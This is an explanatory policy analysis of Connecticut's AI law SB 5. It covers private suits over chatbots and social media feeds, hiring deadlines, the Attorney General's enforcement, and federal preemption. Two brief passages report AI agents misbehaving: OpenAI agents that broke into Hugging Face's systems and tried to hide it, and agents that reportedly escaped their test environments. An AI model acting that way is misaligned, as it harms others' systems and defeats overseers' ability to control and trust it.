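Press reports that parents could sue were accurate only for the committee version of SB 5. The Senate removed the express right to sue in April.

The resulting wording is inconsistent across the two chatbot sections. Section 5, on chatbots for all users, reserves enforcement to the Attorney General and then rules out private suits in two more sentences. Under the first, section 42-110g, the part of the older statute that lets injured people sue, does not apply. The second provides that Section 5 is not "the basis for a private right of action". Section 6, on chatbots for minors, also reserves enforcement to the Attorney General but contains neither of those sentences.

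A court would very likely dismiss a parent's claim that relied on section 6 alone. The parent's lawyer could argue that the legislature left those sentences out of section 6 on purpose, since it had put them in the section just before. But a private suit is a form of enforcement, so "solely by the Attorney General" would mean very little if parents could bring one. The removal of the express right to sue also supports dismissal.

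The missing sentences could still matter in an ordinary negligence case. Connecticut courts sometimes treat the breach of a statute as proof of carelessness if the legislature meant the statute to protect people like the plaintiff from the kind of harm they suffered. A company could argue that section 5's ban on private suits also rules out using section 5 this way, but it would have less support for that argument if a plaintiff used section 6.

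The Act doesn't prevent a family from suing over a death or injury under ordinary law, as the families suing OpenAI have done, because the ban on private suits covers only breaches of section 5. The Act may also give families better evidence, since operators must publish their protocols for users in danger. If a company's website promises to detect suicidal messages but its system has no working detector, the promise could be deceptive whether or not it also breaches section 5. The Connecticut Department of Consumer Protection's *The Connecticut Unfair Trade Practices Act (CUTPA)* says that a person can sue over a deceptive practice even if no statute specifically prohibits it. A family that had paid for the app would have the clearest claim.

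### Can they sue over social media?

The last subsection of section 39 makes a violation an unfair trade practice without specifying who enforces it. The usual rules of the state's older unfair trade practices statute therefore apply, including the right to sue. This omission may be an accident of the merger with Lamont's bill, but courts normally apply the text that the legislature passed.

A person can sue only if they have suffered an "ascertainable loss" of money or property. In *Hinchliffe v. American Motors* (1981), the Connecticut Supreme Court decided that a buyer need not prove the exact amount of the loss, and that getting something other than what was promised can be a loss.

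An easy case would involve a platform that charges teenagers extra for going without a personalised feed, which section 39 generally forbids. If the charge is $3 a month, a family loses $36 a year, too little to justify hiring a lawyer. But the older statute allows class actions and lets courts award legal fees. If 20,000 families paid the charge, the claim would be worth:

20,000 × $36 = $720,000 a year

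The platform's terms of use might get in the way, because many companies require customers to settle disputes individually before a private arbitrator.

The outcome is less clear when a free app shows a 14-year-old a personalised feed without a parent's consent, because his mother has lost no money. If he becomes depressed and she pays for treatment, she has a loss, but she must prove that the feed caused it, and research on social media and mental health would give her limited help.

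One Connecticut case, *Soto v. Bushmaster* (2019), does help her. Families of people murdered at Sandy Hook Elementary School sued companies that made and sold the killer's rifle. The state's Supreme Court accepted that personal injuries can support a claim under the Unfair Trade Practices Act, at least when they result directly from wrongful advertising. A court would have to decide whether to extend that reasoning from an advert to a feed.

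### How long do job applicants have?

An applicant who suspects discrimination has 300 days to complain to the Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities. She can later ask the commission to release the case so she can sue. A court can order the employer to hire her, and can award lost pay, damages and legal fees.

The deadline to complain can pass before the Act requires employers to tell applicants about decision software. A woman rejected for a job on 1 December 2026 has until 27 September 2027 to complain. The disclosure requirement starts on 1 October 2027 and covers only later decisions, so she may never learn that software was involved.

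### Can the Attorney General's office do all this?

The Act gives the Attorney General's office new rules to enforce but no money for investigators or lawyers. Under Section 35, the Attorney General must find a non-profit partner and use whatever funds are available to appoint one technology fellow. The fellow will help the office understand AI, cybersecurity and data privacy, and will advise on proposed legislation and on materials for education and enforcement. The programme ends on 30 June 2029, only 18 months after the social media rules begin.

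One expert can help lawyers ask better questions, but cannot monitor every employer in the state. How far this matters depends on the rule:

- **Chatbots.** An investigator could check 20 apps' published protocols in a day. Testing how the apps treat a pretend 15-year-old would take longer but needs no subpoena.
- **Provenance data.** Anyone can ask a generator for a picture and inspect the file.
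- **Hiring notices and whistleblower channels.** Both are out of public view, so the office will depend mostly on complaints.

The Attorney General must also set the format of the platforms' yearly disclosures before the first is due in March 2028. The figures would be far more useful if every company used the same age groups.

Connecticut Attorney General Tong's main public guidance is an announcement of 16 September 2026, two weeks before the first rules for companies took effect. It has five points on chatbots and children and two on employment. It gives little help to an operator trying to comply, because it omits the rules on provenance data and whistleblowers, which were about to take effect, and does not explain vague terms such as "industry standards".

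The same announcement covers Public Act 26-64, a privacy law with new rules on facial recognition, genetic data, the sale of precise location data, and prices that businesses set using personal data. Tong's office therefore has to explain two large new laws at once. Tong presented both as a response to federal inaction, saying that "Trump's Washington is unable and unwilling to do this work".

His office can also use older laws. Its February 2026 memorandum covers civil rights, privacy, consumer protection and antitrust law, according to EPIC's *Connecticut AG Issues Report on How Existing State Law Applies to AI* (2026). Sheppard's *Connecticut AG Issues Memorandum on Application of Existing Laws to AI* lists tenant screening, credit decisions and insurance claims among the AI uses the memorandum discusses. The Act does not regulate those decisions, so the older laws are still the main protection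 for tenants and borrowers.

### What has Tong done so far?

No lawsuit under the Act was publicly known by early December 2026. This is weak evidence about the office's intentions, because only a few of the rules had been in effect for two months, and the chatbot rules had not yet started.

In September, Tong and US Senator Richard Blumenthal also sought answers from OpenAI after it disclosed that its autonomous agents had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and tried to hide it (Roman (2026), in *CT leaders demand answers from OpenAI over rogue AI agents*). Even if Section 2 of the Act had been in force, it would not have required OpenAI to report the incident to Connecticut. In October, Tong's office asked the state's utilities regulator to review how utility companies use AI (Roman (2026), in *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies*).

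Attorney General Tong has come closest to using the Act in Character.AI's bankruptcy. In November, Connecticut and more than 40 other states asked the court to reject the proposed terms for selling the company's platform and users' chats. More than 2.1 million of the accounts belonged to minors, according to Greenwich Free Press' *CT Attorney General Tong Challenges Plan*. The states objected that the buyer would not have to honour the company's privacy promises. They also argued that the chatbot service already appeared to break consumer protection law, and that from 1 January 2027 it would also break new laws in California, Colorado, New York and Connecticut.

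Joint work like this partly makes up for a small budget, since one state can investigate and share the results with others. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October did something similar, filing separate but coordinated cases in their own courts under their laws on unfair and deceptive practices, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*. This method works best against big national companies, because a small companion app or a local employer is unlikely to interest 40 states.

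Lamont won re-election in a landslide in November 2026, and Republicans lost heavily in the General Assembly (Pazniokas, 2026, *CT Dems say blue wave presents opportunities — and challenges*). Tong also kept his office (Phaneuf and Lockhart, 2026, *Democrats poised to keep CT's constitutional offices*). Their new four-year terms begin in January 2027, so the two men, who announced the social media bill together, should still be in office when its rules start.

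### Why can't the president cancel a state law?

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress makes federal law by passing a bill that the president signs, or by overriding a veto. The president can use an executive order to direct federal officials to sue a state or review a grant, but the order cannot exempt a company in Connecticut from a state law.

Federal agencies can sometimes override state law with their own regulations, but only within powers that Congress has given them. The Supreme Court applied this limit in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), when it stopped the Federal Communications Commission from overriding state rules on how telephone companies account for their equipment.

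Some existing federal statutes already limit the Act. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which covers data about children under 13, bars states from imposing inconsistent liability. Section 39 of Connecticut's Act avoids a clash by excluding any liability that would conflict with that law. Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from many claims about what their users post, could be a bigger problem, because a platform might argue that it conflicts with limits on recommending users' posts. Connecticut's drafters seem to have had Section 230 in mind, because section 39 closely follows its wording in protecting platforms that remove "obscene, lewd, lascivious, filthy" or otherwise objectionable posts.

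### What did Trump order in December 2025?

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on 11 December 2025. The order aims for a "minimally burdensome" national policy, as quoted in Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on “Ensuring a National Policy Framework* (2025). It directs several agencies to challenge and preempt state AI laws, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025).

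**Lawsuits.** The order told the US Attorney General to set up a task force within 30 days to sue states over their AI laws. One suggested argument is that such laws unconstitutionally regulate commerce between states. The Supreme Court made that argument harder in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs even though most of the affected farms were in other states. Connecticut's Act treats local and out-of-state companies alike, so it should be fairly safe from such a challenge. Its social media warning is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, whoever brings it.

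The Department of Commerce had 90 days to list burdensome state laws, including any that require AI models to alter truthful output. A list published on time would have come out in March 2026, before Connecticut passed SB 5. Little in the Act requires such changes anyway, and some rules require truthfulness, such as the one that prohibits a chatbot from claiming to be human.

The order also restricts states' access to federal money, including the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme, according to AGORA's summary, *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. Connecticut's share of that programme is about $144 million, or roughly 0.5% of the state's annual budget. The order targets only what remains after a state has paid to build its networks, so Connecticut would lose less than its full share. A state could also challenge such a condition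 in court if Congress had not authorised it.

The order directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules. It also directed the Federal Trade Commission to explain when a state law that requires changes to an AI model's output conflicts with the federal ban on deception. These instructions give neither agency new powers.

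Under the executive order, White House advisers were to draft a law for Congress that would set one national standard. Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Executive Order on establishing the National Policy Framework* notes that the standard would include protections for children. The order barred the advisers from proposing to override lawful state rules on child safety or on a state's own purchase and use of AI.

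That protection for child safety laws limits only what the advisers can propose to Congress. It does not restrict the lawsuits or the funding conditions, so Connecticut could not rely on it in court if the task force sued over the chatbot rules for minors. Such a suit would be awkward, however, for an administration that had promised to spare laws of this kind.

The order has not stopped states from legislating. In June, six months after the president's warning, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI. Lamont had signed SB 5 weeks earlier. In July, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported on a federal proposal that singled out Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which Colorado had by then repealed. Connecticut's Senate dropped the state's own version of that ban when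 it rewrote SB 5, removing the provision most likely to attract the same criticism. No federal lawsuit against the Act was publicly known by early December.

### What could Congress override?

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a large tax and spending bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That November, after reports that lawmakers might try again, Tong and a bipartisan coalition of 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose a ban, according to *Attorney General Tong Pushes Back on Potential State AI Law Ban* (Connecticut Attorney General's Office, 2025). Trump signed his order about two weeks later.

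The effect on Connecticut would depend on how the federal law is written. The table shows the predicted effects on the Act of two possible laws, the House's 2025 ban and a national standard with the exceptions in Trump's order. The actual effects could differ because courts would have to interpret the final wording.

| Part of the Act | Ban like the House's in 2025 | National standard with the order's exceptions |
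|---|---|---|
| Chatbots and minors | Blocked | Probably spared as child safety |
| Chatbots and adults | Blocked | At risk |
| Hiring notices | Blocked | At risk |
| Discrimination law | Survives, because it also covers decisions made without AI | Probably survives |
| Provenance data | Blocked | At risk |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | Disputed | At risk |
| Layoff disclosure | Probably survives | Probably survives |
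| State agencies' use of AI | Disputed | Spared |
| Social media feeds | Disputed | Probably spared as child safety |

The House ban covered state laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems, but it exempted general laws that treat AI like comparable technology. Section 39 does not mention AI, so Connecticut could argue that the section is a general rule about selecting posts. The platforms would reply that their feeds are AI systems and that section 39 regulates how those feeds work.

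Section 2, which protects employees, regulates how a company treats its staff rather than what its model does, so the state could argue that it is employment law. A company could answer that the rule applies only to firms that train very large models.

If Congress blocked state AI laws but left general ones in place, Tong's February memorandum would become much more important. He could still sue a chatbot company for deceiving customers, but he could no longer enforce the Act's specific rules. He would have to persuade a court, case by case, that a practice such as flattering a lonely teenager is unfair.

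Any bill now before Congress will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session of Congress ends on 3 January 2027, two days after Connecticut's chatbot rules begin.

### Do different state laws cost too much?

NetChoice and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, another trade group for technology companies, have long argued that companies cannot reasonably follow a different set of rules in every state. Trump made the same argument in his order, adding that the burden is heaviest for start-ups. Lamont once shared this worry.

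The best-known cost estimate, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, is about privacy law. The think tank, which favours a single national rule, calculated in 2022 that 50 different state privacy laws could cost the economy more than $1 trillion over ten years. The real cost is probably much lower, because many states still have not passed a privacy law and many of the laws that did pass resemble one another.

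Something similar has happened with parts of the AI patchwork. Connecticut, California and New York use the same thresholds for large AI developers. Connecticut's provenance rule refers to an industry standard that companies can also use in California. Complying with these parts in Connecticut as well should add little cost, and the companies that bear it are large.

The argument is stronger for hiring software and companion chatbots. An employer with offices in Stamford and Manhattan has to notify Stamford applicants before a decision and give Manhattan applicants ten business days' notice, and the two notices must contain different information. A chatbot operator must compare Connecticut's list of eight manipulative techniques with New York's longer one. If adapting to each new state cost $20,000 in legal advice and testing, ten states would cost $200,000, which might pay for an engineer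 at a start-up but would make no difference to Google. State laws without an exemption for small companies can therefore help the largest ones.

Platforms can often handle differing state laws by following the strictest state's rules everywhere, but not always. Section 39's rule on deleting age-check data has exceptions only for federal and Connecticut law. If another state required platforms to keep such data as proof of compliance, a platform could not use one system for both states. It would have to sort users by location, and so collect more information about them.

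These costs are a good reason for a single national rule, but a much weaker one for the House's 2025 ban, which would have removed the state rules without replacing them. The attorneys general are open to federal rules. In September 2026, 26 of them, including Tong, urged Congress to regulate the most advanced AI systems immediately, after reports of AI agents escaping from their test environments (Connecticut Daily Intel (2026), in *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI*). *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes the group as bipartisan.

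The main dispute is whether a federal AI law should let states set stricter rules. Federal minimum wage law does. The federal minimum is $7.25 an hour, and Connecticut set its own at $16.94 for 2026. A similar AI law would protect people in states that have done nothing and leave Connecticut's stricter rules in place. But companies would still have to check what each state had added, so trade groups would not get the single set of rules they want.
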